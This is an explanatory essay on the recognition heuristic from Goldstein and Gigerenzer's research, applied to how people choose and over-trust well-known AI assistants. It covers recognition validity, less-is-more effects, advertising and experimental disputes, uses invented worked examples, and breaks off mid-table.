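# The recognition heuristic and over-trust in well-known AI assistants

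## The recognition heuristic and the question it raises about AI assistants

The recognition heuristic is a rule of thumb for comparing two things a person knows very little about: if only one of the names is familiar, pick that one. The psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave its standard statement in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002). They introduced it with a question they had put to about a dozen Americans and Germans: which has the larger population, San Diego or San Antonio? Roughly two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly answered San Diego.

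The Germans seem to have done better because they knew less. All of them had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. For those people, the unfamiliar name was a clue that San Antonio was smaller, since Germans tend to hear of very large American cities eventually. The Americans knew both names, so they had no such clue. The demonstration is tiny, and the rule explains only part of the result, because the Germans who knew both cities must have arrived at San Diego some other way.

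The answer is also no longer correct. In the 1990 census, San Diego had 1,110,549 inhabitants and San Antonio had 935,933, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts*. By July 2025, San Antonio had an estimated 1,548,422 inhabitants and San Diego had 1,406,106, according to the Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026). A German who has heard only of San Diego and reasons the same way today would be wrong.

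People choosing among AI assistants (conversational products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) are often in the Germans' position. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of these assistants. Of these, 98.9% had heard of ChatGPT and 44.5% had heard of its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, so more than half had heard of ChatGPT but not DeepSeek. Among those who had heard of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, and for Gemini the figure was 60%. Zou suspects that this is because OpenAI and Google are famous, but the survey cannot confirm it. Zou also treats trust largely as confidence that a company will handle sensitive information responsibly, which is different from confidence in its assistant's answers. Still, the figures make it reasonable to ask whether people believe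 a famous assistant because they have heard of it, and how often that misleads them.

### Criterion, reference class and levels of knowledge

In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's terms, a person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that the recognized object has the higher value on the *criterion*, which is the quantity the person wants to judge and cannot look up. The criterion was population for the cities, and for AI assistants it is usually the accuracy of their answers.

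The recognition heuristic does not apply when someone already knows the criterion, because there is nothing to infer. *The recognition heuristic* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2011), a review of the first decade of research, gives the example of Madoff, whom people recognize as a money manager without concluding that he was reputable, because they have direct knowledge on that point. A lawyer who has checked fifty of an assistant's citations is in much the same position and has better evidence than the assistant's name.

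The *reference class* is the set of objects from which the pair comes, such as the 128 contestants in the men's singles at Wimbledon. Without one, nobody can work out how often the familiar option is the right one. The pair also has to be a fair draw from the class. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, some people suspected a trick question and chose Milwaukee, though they had never heard of it. With AI assistants the class is usually vague, but it matters whether it includes every assistant on the market or only the handful that a phone offers by default.

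As for what it means to recognize something, Goldstein and Gigerenzer distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- An object is *unrecognized* if the person has never come across it.
- It is *merely recognized* if the person has come across it and knows nothing else about it. (Scots has a verb, "to tartle", for being in this state about someone's face.)
- Above that is recognition with further knowledge, such as who makes the thing and what it is good for.

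The recognition heuristic distinguishes only between objects a person has encountered before and objects they haven't. Someone who once saw the word "Gemini" on the side of a bus and someone who uses Gemini every day both count as recognizing it, and the rule doesn't use anything else the daily user knows. That is a strong assumption, and psychologists still dispute how many people decide this way.

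There is good evidence that recognition can work separately from other knowledge. Goldstein and Gigerenzer cite the case of R. F. R., a policeman with amnesia so severe that he had difficulty identifying his wife and mother. When he was shown photographs of a famous person and an unknown one, he could point to the famous one as accurately as healthy people could, although he struggled to recall anything about the people he picked.

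The recognition heuristic also models only judgments made from memory. Goldstein points out that it does not cover a shopper who reads the specifications on the box of an unknown product, because the box supplies information that memory could not. By the same reasoning, it does not cover a person who compares two assistants' answers side by side or consults a table of test scores. The heuristic therefore fits deciding which assistant to open much better than reading what it has written.

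### Recognition validity

How well the rule works for a given person depends on a number that Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the recognition validity, written α. Take every pair in the reference class in which the person recognizes one object and not the other. Let R be the number of those pairs in which the recognized object really does have the higher criterion value, and W the number in which it has the lower. Then

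α = R / (R + W)

If α is 1, the familiar name is always the right choice. At 0.5 the rule does no better than chance, and below 0.5 it does worse.

How well the recognition heuristic works can depend heavily on which names a person knows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the market consists of six assistants, ranked by accuracy from 1 (the best) to 6 (the worst). Ana has heard only of the assistants ranked 1 and 4, and Ben only of those ranked 3 and 5. Each knows two assistants and does not know the other four, so the heuristic applies to 2 × 4 = 8 pairs for each person.

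| Person | Known assistant | Less accurate unknown assistants (rule right) | More accurate unknown assistants (rule wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rank 1 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | none |
| Ana | Rank 4 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 |
| Ben | Rank 3 | 4, 6 | 1, 2 |
| Ben | Rank 5 | 6 | 1, 2, 4 |

For Ana the rule is right in 6 pairs and wrong in 2, so α = 6/8 = 0.75. For Ben it is right in 3 and wrong in 5, so α = 3/8 = 0.375. Six assistants make 15 pairs, and the rule doesn't apply to the other 7 because Ana and Ben each know both names in one pair and neither name in six.

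Ben would do better to pick the name he has never heard, which would be right in 5 out of 8 pairs. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's heuristic allows for this by choosing the unrecognized object when recognition and the criterion are negatively correlated. But Ben cannot tell from memory that the correlation is negative. He would need the accuracy ranking to compute α, and if he had the ranking, he would not need the heuristic.

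Ana's α also depends on which assistants are in the reference class. If the makers of the two worst assistants withdraw them from the market, Ana still knows ranks 1 and 4, but only ranks 2 and 3 are unknown to her. Rank 1 beats both of them and rank 4 loses to both, so her α drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the rule is now no better for her than guessing.

How well recognition works also depends on what it is used to predict. Name recognition of Swiss cities predicts their population well, with an α of 0.86, but barely predicts their distance from the centre of Switzerland, for which Goldstein gives an α of 0.51. There is no reason to assume that an assistant's fame predicts its accuracy equally well for programming and medical questions.

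### Trust, reliance and over-trust

The recognition heuristic ranks two assistants, which is different from trusting either one. The usual definitions of trust come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). According to *Trust Us*, a more recent analysis of trust in AI, theirs is one of the two papers that researchers cite most often for a definition. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help an individual reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which for an AI assistant means acting on its answer.

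Trust and reliance usually go together, but either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to engage it. A student may doubt an assistant's answer and paste it in anyway because the essay is due in ten minutes.

Lee and See define over-trust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For an AI assistant, the relevant capability is accuracy on the task, so over-trust means more trust than that accuracy warrants. People can over-trust even a good assistant, for example by completely trusting one that is right nine times out of ten.

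*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) reports an experiment that suggests how easily over-trust arises. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an advisor, and could then change their answers. Some had an AI assistant with a record of arguing for correct answers, and others had one with a record of arguing for wrong answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the consistently right one (38%). These figures measure reliance rather than trust itself. The experiment varied the assistant's accuracy but not its name, so it doesn't show whether people rely even more on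 a wrong assistant when it is well known.

The recognition heuristic addresses which assistant is better, not whether a particular answer is right. Ana's α would be 0.75 whether the best assistant in her market answered 95% of questions correctly or 55%, because α depends only on how the assistants rank against each other. Lee and See describe trust as having high functional specificity when it follows the capabilities of a system's separate functions, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Trust based on a name alone has neither, because the name is the same for every answer, good or bad. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, a person can use recognition to be wary of strangers, but not to decide which of the people they recognize deserve trust.

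### Heuristics as tools and heuristics as errors

The idea came from an experiment that didn't go as planned. For his dissertation, Ulrich Hoffrage, a member of Gigerenzer's research group, needed one easy and one hard set of questions for German students. He chose the populations of German cities as the easy set and of American cities as the hard one, but the students scored slightly higher on the American cities. As Goldstein tells it, the group spent days looking for an explanation, until Anton Kühberger pointed out that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had already mentioned familiarity as a clue in an earlier article. Gigerenzer and Goldstein published the rule in 1996 as the "recognition principle", one step in a longer decision procedure, and later presented it as a heuristic in its own right. They call the pattern in Hoffrage's data, where people judge better when they know less, a less-is-more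 effect.

The rule belongs to a research programme on "fast and frugal heuristics" that Gigerenzer and colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. They describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules that each suit some environments and fail in others. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define heuristics as processes that ignore part of the available information, and insist that only evidence can settle how well they work. The programme's standard of good judgment is "ecological rationality", which is how well a rule fits the environment in which a person uses it.

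This was a reaction against how psychologists had used the word since about 1970, especially Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who mostly used heuristics to explain why people's judgments depart from logic and probability theory. Goldstein and Gigerenzer complain that this approach takes an ideal statistical procedure, removes some of the steps, and supposes that the mind carries out the rest. Kahneman and Tversky might not have accepted that description. Goldstein and Gigerenzer also wanted rules precise enough to test. They define recognition as a yes-or-no matter of whether an item is in memory at all, whereas the older "availability" heuristic concerns how easily items already in memory come to mind, which is a matter of degree.

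When a person opens ChatGPT because it is the only assistant they have heard of, researchers in the two traditions would interpret the choice differently. Those in the older tradition would see a shortcut that replaces a proper comparison, and would naturally study how it misleads. Goldstein and Gigerenzer would see a bet that may be good or bad depending on the value of α among AI assistants, which researchers would need to measure.

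They also don't assume that the measurement will come out well. They warn that a firm may spend its money on advertising, which raises recognition directly, instead of on research that would improve the product. If the maker of the worst of the six assistants runs a campaign and Ana learns its name, she recognizes the assistants ranked 1, 4 and 6, and the rule applies to 9 pairs. It is right in 4 of them and wrong in 5, so her α falls from 0.75 to 0.44, although every assistant is exactly as accurate as before.

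## When name recognition leads to correct choices

The recognition validity, α, covers only pairs in which a person knows one name and not the other. Someone comparing AI assistants will also come across pairs in which they know both names or neither, and the recognition heuristic can't help with those. So a person with a high α can still choose badly overall. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculated what share of all possible pairs someone should get right if they follow the heuristic whenever it applies. The result depends on both α and how many names the person knows, and knowing more names sometimes lowers that share.

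### The expected share of correct choices

Suppose that a reference class contains N objects and that a person recognizes n of them, which leaves N − n unfamiliar. The class has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, of three kinds:

- In n(N − n) pairs the person recognizes exactly one object. They pick it, and they are right with probability α.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs they recognize neither object, so they guess and are right half the time.
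- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs they recognize both. They have to fall back on whatever else they know about the two objects, and they are right with probability β, the *knowledge validity*. A β of 0.5 would mean that this further knowledge is worthless.

Dividing each count by the total number of pairs gives the share of each kind. Call these shares p₁ (one object recognized), p₀ (neither) and p₂ (both):

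- p₁ = 2n(N − n) / (N(N − 1))
- p₀ = (N − n)(N − n − 1) / (N(N − 1))
- p₂ = n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Multiplying each share by the chance of being right and adding the results gives the expected share of correct choices, f(n):

f(n) = p₁α + p₀/2 + p₂β

The three terms are the contributions of recognition, lucky guesses, and further knowledge, in that order. Someone who has heard of nothing (n = 0) scores 1/2, and someone who has heard of everything (n = N) scores β. People can use the heuristic most often when they recognize half the names, because n(N − n) is largest then.

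Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with three Parisian sisters who take a school test on which of two cities is larger, using the 100 largest cities in Germany. The youngest has never heard of Germany, so she guesses throughout and gets 50%. The eldest has studied hard and has heard of all 100 cities, but using what else she knows about them, she gets only 60%. The middle sister has picked up 50 of the names at her parents' cocktail parties. When she recognizes both cities, she also chooses correctly 60% of the time (β = 0.6). When she recognizes only one, it is the larger city 80% of the time (α = 0.8).

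The test has 4,950 possible pairs. The middle sister recognizes exactly one city in 2,500 of them and gets 2,000 of those right. She recognizes neither city in 1,225 pairs, where guessing should give her 612.5 correct answers. She recognizes both in another 1,225, where her knowledge should give her 735. Her expected total is 3,347.5 correct answers, or about 68%. She beats her elder sister by almost eight percentage points, although her sister knows everything about German cities that she does.

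The same calculation works for AI assistants. In an invented market of ten assistants, a person has heard of four and has a β of 0.6. The table shows how many correct choices to expect at three values of α.

| Pairs | Number | Correct if α = 0.8 | Correct if α = 0.5 | Correct if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant known | 24 | 19.2 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Neither known | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
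| Both known | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| All pairs | 45 | 30.3 (67%) | 23.1 (51%) | 20.7 (46%) |

At α = 0.8, this person does better than someone with the same β who knows all ten names and would get 60% right. At α = 0.5, they do worse than that, and barely better than chance. At α = 0.4, they would do better if they had never heard of any assistant and tossed a coin every time. Even if the better-known assistant were always the more accurate one, this person would get only 78% right, because they know neither name in a third of the pairs.

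Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested the formula on 16 Chicago students who had compared the 30 largest German cities in pairs. They rescored the answers as if the test had covered only the 29 largest cities, then the 28 largest, and so on down to two. Each time, they used the students' lists of familiar cities to predict whether average accuracy would rise or fall, without fitting anything to the answers. The predicted direction was right in 26 of 28 cases. The students scored higher than the formula predicted, as one would expect, because Goldstein and Gigerenzer had set β at 0.5 for simplicity and the students' true β was a little higher.

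### When knowing fewer names helps

The middle sister's advantage is a less-is-more effect. We can see when it arises by considering a person who knows n names and learns one more.

The new name forms pairs with the N − n − 1 names that are still unfamiliar. The person used to guess in these pairs and can now use recognition, which is worth an extra α − 1/2 in each. But the new name also forms pairs with the n names the person already knew. Recognition used to settle those pairs, and now the person has to use their further knowledge, which costs α − β in each. The expected number of correct choices therefore changes by

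(N − n − 1)(α − 1/2) − n(α − β)

The first few names usually bring more gain than loss, because many objects are still unfamiliar and few are familiar. The last name brings no gain, because no unfamiliar objects remain. If α is greater than β, it brings only a loss, so as long as both stay constant, someone who knows every name but one will always do better than someone who knows them all. If α is no greater than β and no worse than chance, learning a new name never does any harm. Goldstein and Gigerenzer reach the same condition with calculus, by finding the peak of the curve f(n).

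With ten assistants, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, learning a sixth name raises the expected number of correct choices across all pairs by 0.2, and learning a seventh lowers it by 0.3. Accuracy peaks at 69% with six names and falls to 60% with ten. *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* (Lee, 2015) uses these values to explain the effect.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer acknowledge that α and β usually don't stay constant as one person learns more names, and they ran a simulation without that assumption. A program learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with those best known to Chicago students, and they tested it on every pair of cities after each new name. When it used recognition alone, its accuracy rose and then fell. They then gave it two useful facts about each city it recognized: whether the city had hosted an exposition and whether it had a major-league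 football team. Even so, it got fewer answers right when it knew all 83 cities and both facts about each than when it recognized only 23. With nine facts per city, the effect almost vanished.

In *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, Smithson (2010) showed that once α and β can vary, comparing them is not enough to determine whether a less-is-more effect occurs. In one example, a person recognizes the items ranked 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten. α is 0.708 and β is 0.933, so the simple condition (α > β) rules out a less-is-more effect. Yet this person gets 76% of all pairs right, while someone who recognizes all ten items and uses the same knowledge gets only 67%, because that knowledge works very well for the six familiar items and poorly for the rest. In a second example, α is greater than β, but the person who recognizes six items gets 62% and the one who recognizes all ten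 gets 78%.

In these examples, it matters which names a person learns first. If the person in Smithson's first example next learns the name of the sixth-ranked item, α rises only from 0.708 to 0.714, but if they learn the name of the worst item instead, it drops to 0.524. When a person knows nine of the ten names, accuracy is 73% if the missing item ranks eighth or tenth, 67% if it ranks sixth and 64% if it ranks third. Knowing how many AI assistants a person can name is therefore not enough to work out how well recognition will serve them.

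### Looking for the effect in people

The less-is-more effect is much easier to derive than to observe. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 University of Chicago students on the 22 largest American cities and the 22 largest German ones. The students averaged 71.1% on the American cities and 71.4% on the German cities, of which they recognized only about half. The scores are effectively tied, which is still surprising because many Americans can name their country's three largest cities in order, and that alone is enough to get 63% on the American test.

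The results are weak partly because the predicted effect is often tiny. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, calculates that with α = 0.8 and β = 0.7, a person who recognizes the ideal number of names would be only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than one who recognizes them all. Pachur also collected ten data sets on cities, islands, companies, hockey players, football teams and musicians. In all ten, recognition was on average more accurate than further knowledge, so the simple condition predicts a less-is-more effect in each, but only some show signs of one.

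Pachur's main explanation is that people who have heard of more things also tend to know more about them. In nine of the ten data sets, β was higher among people who recognized more objects. Pachur's simulations show that this pattern shrinks the effect and can eliminate it, even when α is greater than β on average. Something similar is likely with AI assistants, because someone who can name eight of them has probably tried several. The formula is then inaccurate if the same β is used for that person as for someone who can name two.

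In Lee's experiment, the condition held but the effect did not appear. Lee asked 225 students in California to compare cities in four countries and say which they recognized. When they recognized only one city and chose it, they were right 74% of the time. When they recognized both, they were right 64% of the time. But students who recognized a moderate number of cities did no better than those who recognized nearly all of them. If anything, accuracy rose slowly with the number of familiar cities, and the data favoured a straight line over an inverted U by at least 15 to 1. Lee attributes the mismatch to the assumption that α is constant, because recognition worked better for students who knew very few or very many of the cities than for those in between.

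A high α still helps people choose well, whether or not they would do even better if they recognized fewer names. The evidence doesn't support advising people to avoid learning about more assistants.

### How a name comes to carry information

People can use whether they have heard of something to judge its size or quality. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this with three linked elements: the criterion being judged, a *mediator* in the environment, and the person's memory. In their example, the criterion is a university's endowment, which is often confidential. Newspapers, the mediator, may mention richer universities more often, which makes readers more likely to recognize their names. Readers can then use recognition to judge endowments they cannot look up.

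Three measures describe how the criterion, the mediator and memory are related. The *ecological correlation* is between the criterion and the mediator, here endowments and newspaper mentions. The *surrogate correlation* is between the mediator and memory, here newspaper mentions and the number of people who recognize the name. The *recognition validity* relates memory to the criterion.

To measure all three, Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles from January 1985 to July 1997 that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Berlin appeared in 3,484. They also asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. They then repeated the study with American cities, counting articles in the German weekly *Die Zeit* and asking 30 students at the University of Salzburg.

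| Correlation | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
|---|---|---|
| Population and newspaper mentions (ecological) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Newspaper mentions and recognition (surrogate) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Recognition and population | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The last row is a correlation, so it is not on the same scale as α. Recognition is useless at a correlation of 0 or an α of 0.5.

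In both countries, recognition of a city was most strongly connected to its newspaper coverage, more so than to its population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose, for example, are large cities that got little coverage, and few foreigners had heard of them. The study can't show that coverage caused the recognition, since people also hear about cities from films, friends and football. But it does show that recognizing a name can be a decent guide even if nobody intended it to be.

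How good a guide it is varies a lot. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 20 residents of Berlin which items they recognized on ten lists, calculated an α for each person and took the average. Some of the results were:

| List | Average α |
|---|---|
| Cities in India (10 largest) | 0.95 |
| Cities in France (20 largest) | 0.87 |
| Mountains (10 highest) | 0.85 |
| Deserts (10 largest) | 0.80 |
| Rivers (10 longest) | 0.69 |
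| Banks in the United States (10 largest) | 0.68 |
| Seas (10 largest) | 0.64 |

The banks are the only companies on the lists, and they come near the bottom. Their position is weak evidence about companies in general, because rivers and seas, which don't advertise, do about as badly. The banks were also compared by size, which is easier to connect with fame than a product's accuracy is. A bank with more customers has more people talking about it, but an assistant may not become better known by making fewer mistakes.

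### How the link breaks

The chain can fail at the first connection, when the mediator stops reflecting the criterion. Pachur distinguishes false alarms, in which the media give a lot of attention to something that ranks low, from misses, in which they give little attention to something that ranks high. An inaccurate assistant that gets into the news because of a lawsuit or an embarrassing answer would be a false alarm, and a very accurate one that only specialists write about would be a miss.

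Recognition can also become a worse guide over time. Pachur points out that in competitive fields such as sport and the stock market, rankings change quickly, especially near the top, and recognition is slow to catch up. City rankings change too, though more slowly, which is why a German who goes by San Diego's fame now gets the answer wrong. Smithson adds that the objects being compared may improve or decline, and that new ones may appear and old ones drop out. All of this happens with AI assistants. A person may have learned a name when the product behind it was the best available, and will still recognize the name after a competitor has overtaken the product.

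A firm can also directly influence the second connection by buying the kind of advertising that Goldstein and Gigerenzer warn about. Recognition follows the media more closely than it follows the facts, so such advertising can make people recognize a name without the criterion playing any part.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer add that a firm that wants only recognition doesn't need to describe its product in its advertisements. Their example is the photographer Oliviero Toscani's campaign for the clothing company Benetton. The advertisements neither showed nor described the clothes. They put the company's name beside shocking pictures, including a corpse in a pool of blood and a man dying of AIDS. Toscani reported that the campaign made Benetton one of the five best-known names in the world, ahead of Chanel. He was judging his own campaign, and his claim is about how many people knew the name,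 not whether they thought better of the clothes.

Advertising doesn't always lower α. If the makers of the most accurate assistants also spent the most on advertising, their ads would make fame a better guide to accuracy. But people who recognize a name usually can't tell how they learned it, or what the firm would have had to do to deserve that recognition.

### Names that people learned in a laboratory

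Goldstein and Gigerenzer also tested whether exposure to a name alone can influence people's choices. They invited 16 Munich residents to the laboratory four times, about a week apart. In the first session, the participants saw the names of 75 large American cities, said which ones they had heard of, and wrote each name as it would be spelled in German. They then chose the city they thought was larger in each of 300 random pairs, and did the same with new random pairs in the second and third weeks. The researchers told them only that the cities were American.

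In the fourth week, 100 of the questions paired a city that a participant had first encountered in the earlier laboratory sessions with one that was completely new to them. Participants had seen only the first city's name and had learned nothing that bore on its population. They still picked it 74.3% of the time, when they should have picked it about half the time if seeing the name a few times had made no difference.

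Another 100 questions repeated pairs from the first week in which the participant had known one city and not the other. Participants chose the unfamiliar city 9.6% of the time in the first week and 17.2% of the time in the fourth, after seeing its name repeatedly. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer present as a less-is-more effect that came from learning. The drop is small and the evidence for it is weak. With 16 participants, it passes the usual threshold for significance only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The preference for names from earlier sessions is much larger, and more relevant to a product whose name people see on billboards and in the corner of their email.

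There is some doubt about how far this result generalizes. In the later review, Goldstein restricts the recognition heuristic to names people learn in ordinary life and describes the Munich study as a test outside that limit. Other experiments in which researchers created recognition by repeating names within a single session mostly found that people relied on it less. The Munich participants also gave less weight to names learned in the laboratory than to names they already knew, since in the first week they chose the city they really knew in about 90% of cases. But an advertisement seen on the way to work is part of ordinary life, so a name learned from it probably falls within Goldstein's limit, even though a firm paid for the advertisement.

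### The reference class and the choice of pair

The formula for f(n) averages over every pair in a class and treats each pair as equally likely to come up. It therefore depends on Goldstein's two preconditions, that the reference class is meaningful and that the pair is drawn fairly from it.

In an experiment that lacked a reference class, Oppenheimer asked Stanford students to compare the populations of real places, such as Chernobyl, Cupertino and Nantucket, with those of invented cities, such as "Heingjing". The students chose the real place less than half the time, and Oppenheimer concluded that they were not using the recognition heuristic. Goldstein replies that no real class contains both Nantucket and Heingjing, so there is no α that the students could have used to decide whether to rely on recognition. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but the students probably knew why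 they had heard of these places (a nuclear disaster, a nearby suburb, a limerick), and in each case the reason had nothing to do with population. People who know an assistant only from a scandal can be in the same position.

AI assistants belong to real classes, but a person can confuse one class with another. The class of all assistants in an app store includes abandoned and amateur products, and the famous names would probably be better than most of them. Among the five or six leading assistants, fame might be almost no help in judging which is more accurate. Someone who has learned from experience that well-known software is usually better than unknown software may be applying that lesson about the first class to a choice within the second.

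The second precondition is harder to check. Goldstein thinks that people can easily notice when there is no meaningful class, but often can't tell when somebody has hand-picked the pair. In an experiment by Pohl, participants compared mountains from a class in which recognition is a good guide to height, but Pohl had selected a sample in which it was almost useless. The participants kept choosing the mountains they recognized. Goldstein tentatively suggests that people assume a fair draw unless something makes them suspicious.

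The assistants that people compare are seldom chosen at random. If a colleague recommends an assistant that a person has never heard of, the colleague presumably chose it because it did something well, and most unknown assistants are never recommended. If a magazine covered only little-known assistants that beat ChatGPT at some task, a reader who relied on name recognition would be wrong about every pair in the magazine, even if ChatGPT were better than almost everything else on the market.

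## Whether people decide by recognition alone

The formula for f(n) assumes that a person who knows only one of two names always picks that one. Goldstein and Gigerenzer claimed that people do decide this way when recognition is a good guide. They also made the stronger claim that nothing else a person knows about the familiar object can reverse the choice. Psychologists call such a rule *noncompensatory*. Critics have mostly attacked the stronger claim.

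### How often people pick the name they know

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 22 students at the University of Chicago which of two German cities had more people, and which cities they had heard of. When students had heard of only one city in a pair, they picked it 90% of the time on average. This figure is the *accordance rate*, the share of such pairs in which a person picks the recognized object, whatever the reason. Later studies found similar rates. Goldstein cites 95% for comparisons of hockey players' career points, and 80–90% for forecasts of tennis matches, football matches and elections. The forecasts are useful evidence because nobody could already know the answer.

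Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested whether people decide by recognition alone by giving 21 students a reason to go against it. They told the students that German cities with a team in the top football league are larger than cities without one in about 78% of cases, and taught them which of several familiar cities had a team. In the critical pairs, one city was familiar but had no team, and the other was unfamiliar. The students still chose the familiar city as the larger one in 273 of 296 such pairs, or 92%.

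That number is hard to interpret on its own. Richter and Späth, in *Recognition is used as one cue among others*, object that Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported only the critical pairs. If the students had chosen familiar cities 99% of the time when those cities did have a team, the football information would have affected their choices. Richter and Späth also doubt that American students, who mostly don't follow football, thought the information was very useful for judging population.

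### Evidence that other facts matter

In Oppenheimer's other experiment, students compared invented cities with small towns near Stanford, such as Sausalito, instead of places like Chernobyl. They chose the real town only 37% of the time. Goldstein replies that the students presumably knew Sausalito was tiny (it has about 7,000 inhabitants), so they could work out the answer without a heuristic.

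This reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, points out that Goldstein and Gigerenzer had considered objects that people recognize *because* they score low, and had written that the heuristic still predicts people will choose the recognized object. Oppenheimer tested this prediction. Pohl, Vitouch and Marewski, who edited a journal issue on the dispute, note that critics may have seen the heuristic as a moving target. The later version is more believable but harder to refute, because a defender can explain an awkward result by saying that the participants already knew the answer.

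Newell and Fernandez ran a version of the football study that included the missing comparison. Goldstein reports that their participants chose the familiar city 98% of the time when they had learned it had a team, and 64% when they had learned it didn't. Their beliefs about the unfamiliar city also mattered. They chose the familiar city 86% of the time when the other was unlikely to have a team, and 77% when it was likely to have one.

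Richter and Späth replaced football with a clue that their participants took seriously. In a pilot study, students in Cologne rated an international airport as the best of six clues to the size of an American city. Another 28 students learned that four familiar cities had such an airport and four did not, then compared familiar cities with cities that few of the students had heard of. They chose the familiar city as larger 98% of the time if they had learned that it had an airport, 94% if they had learned nothing about whether it had one, and 82% if they had learned that it had none.

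Their experiment on airlines is closer to a choice between products. Thirty-two students memorized three facts about each of 16 airlines that most students know: whether its home country was rich, whether it had a good reputation, and whether it had a bad accident record. They then chose the safer airline in each pair as quickly as possible. They chose an unknown airline over a familiar one 2% of the time when all three facts favoured the familiar airline, and 33% of the time when all three counted against it. Their decisions also took about 50% longer in the second case (1,465 milliseconds instead of 951).

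These results show that people's choices respond to facts about the familiar option, but also that a familiar name strongly influences them. Students preferred a familiar airline to an unknown one about two thirds of the time, even when they had just learned that the familiar airline had a poor reputation, a bad safety record and a poor home country.

Richter and Späth found a similar mixture when 42 students judged which of two animal species had the larger population. When the students had merely heard of a rare species and did not recognize the common one, they chose the rare one 67% of the time. Recognition had much less influence when they knew whether the familiar species was endangered. Richter and Späth concede that this is a weaker test because fame may be a poor guide to population size, in which case even a defender of the heuristic wouldn't expect people to use it.

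### Averages and individuals

Goldstein and Gigerenzer answered that averages can hide what individuals do. An average of 82% could mean that everyone gave some weight to the airport information, or that most people ignored it and a few paid close attention to it. They obtained the individual data from Richter and Späth, and Goldstein reports the reanalysis. Each student had made 32 choices in which the airport information counted against the familiar city. Seventeen of the 28 students chose the familiar city at least 31 times, and none consistently chose the unfamiliar one.

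So a majority behaved as the strict rule predicts. But Goldstein also reports that 39% of the students followed recognition less often when the airport information contradicted it, which is too many to dismiss as odd cases. A later study by Pachur, Bröder and Marewski found a more even split. They taught participants three facts about British cities, and 54 of 105 people always chose the city they recognized, even when the facts counted against it.

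Pohl points out that a person who always chooses the familiar city may still consider the contrary facts and find them too weak to change the decision. Their choices would then be the same as those of someone who never considered the facts. Response times can help tell these people apart, because weighing conflicting facts should take time. Pachur (2011), in *The limited value of precise tests of the recognition heuristic*, reanalysed the times of the 105 participants, allowing for how quickly they recognized each name. Those who sometimes chose the unfamiliar city were considerably slower when more facts counted against the familiar one. The 54 who always chose the familiar city also slowed down, but much less.

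### Separating recognition from other knowledge

The accordance rate overstates how often people use the recognition heuristic because people can choose the familiar name for other reasons. Someone may pick Munich over a city they have never heard of because they know it has a famous football club and an international airport. What people know about a famous thing usually counts in its favour, so recognition and further knowledge tend to lead to the same choice.

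Guessing also inflates the rate at which people choose the recognized object. Pohl gives the example of a person who chooses it 70% of the time. If the other 30% of choices were guesses, about another 30% should be guesses that happened to favor the recognized object. That leaves only 40% of choices that recognition might explain.

Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl developed a statistical model, the *r-model*, to estimate how often people really decide by recognition alone. It belongs to a family called multinomial processing trees, which treat each answer as the end of a path through a few hidden steps and estimate how likely people are to take each branch. Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, describe how it works:

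1. The researcher sorts the pairs by whether the person recognizes both objects, one or neither.
2. When the person recognizes both, they answer correctly with probability b. This is the knowledge validity, which the earlier formulas call β.
3. When they recognize neither, they guess correctly with probability g.
4. When they recognize one, they rely on recognition alone with probability r. They then choose the recognized object, which is correct with probability a (the recognition validity, α).
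5. Otherwise, with probability 1 − r, they use something else, and are correct with probability b. They may end up with either object.

An invented example shows how the model can recover r from the answers. Suppose a person compares 100 pairs of AI assistants and knows only one name in each pair. The known assistant is more accurate in 80 of the pairs (a = 0.8). The person goes by recognition alone in half of the pairs (r = 0.5). In the other half, they use what else they know, which gives the right answer 70% of the time (b = 0.7).

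| How the person decides | Picks the known assistant when it is better | Picks the known assistant when it is worse |
|---|---|---|
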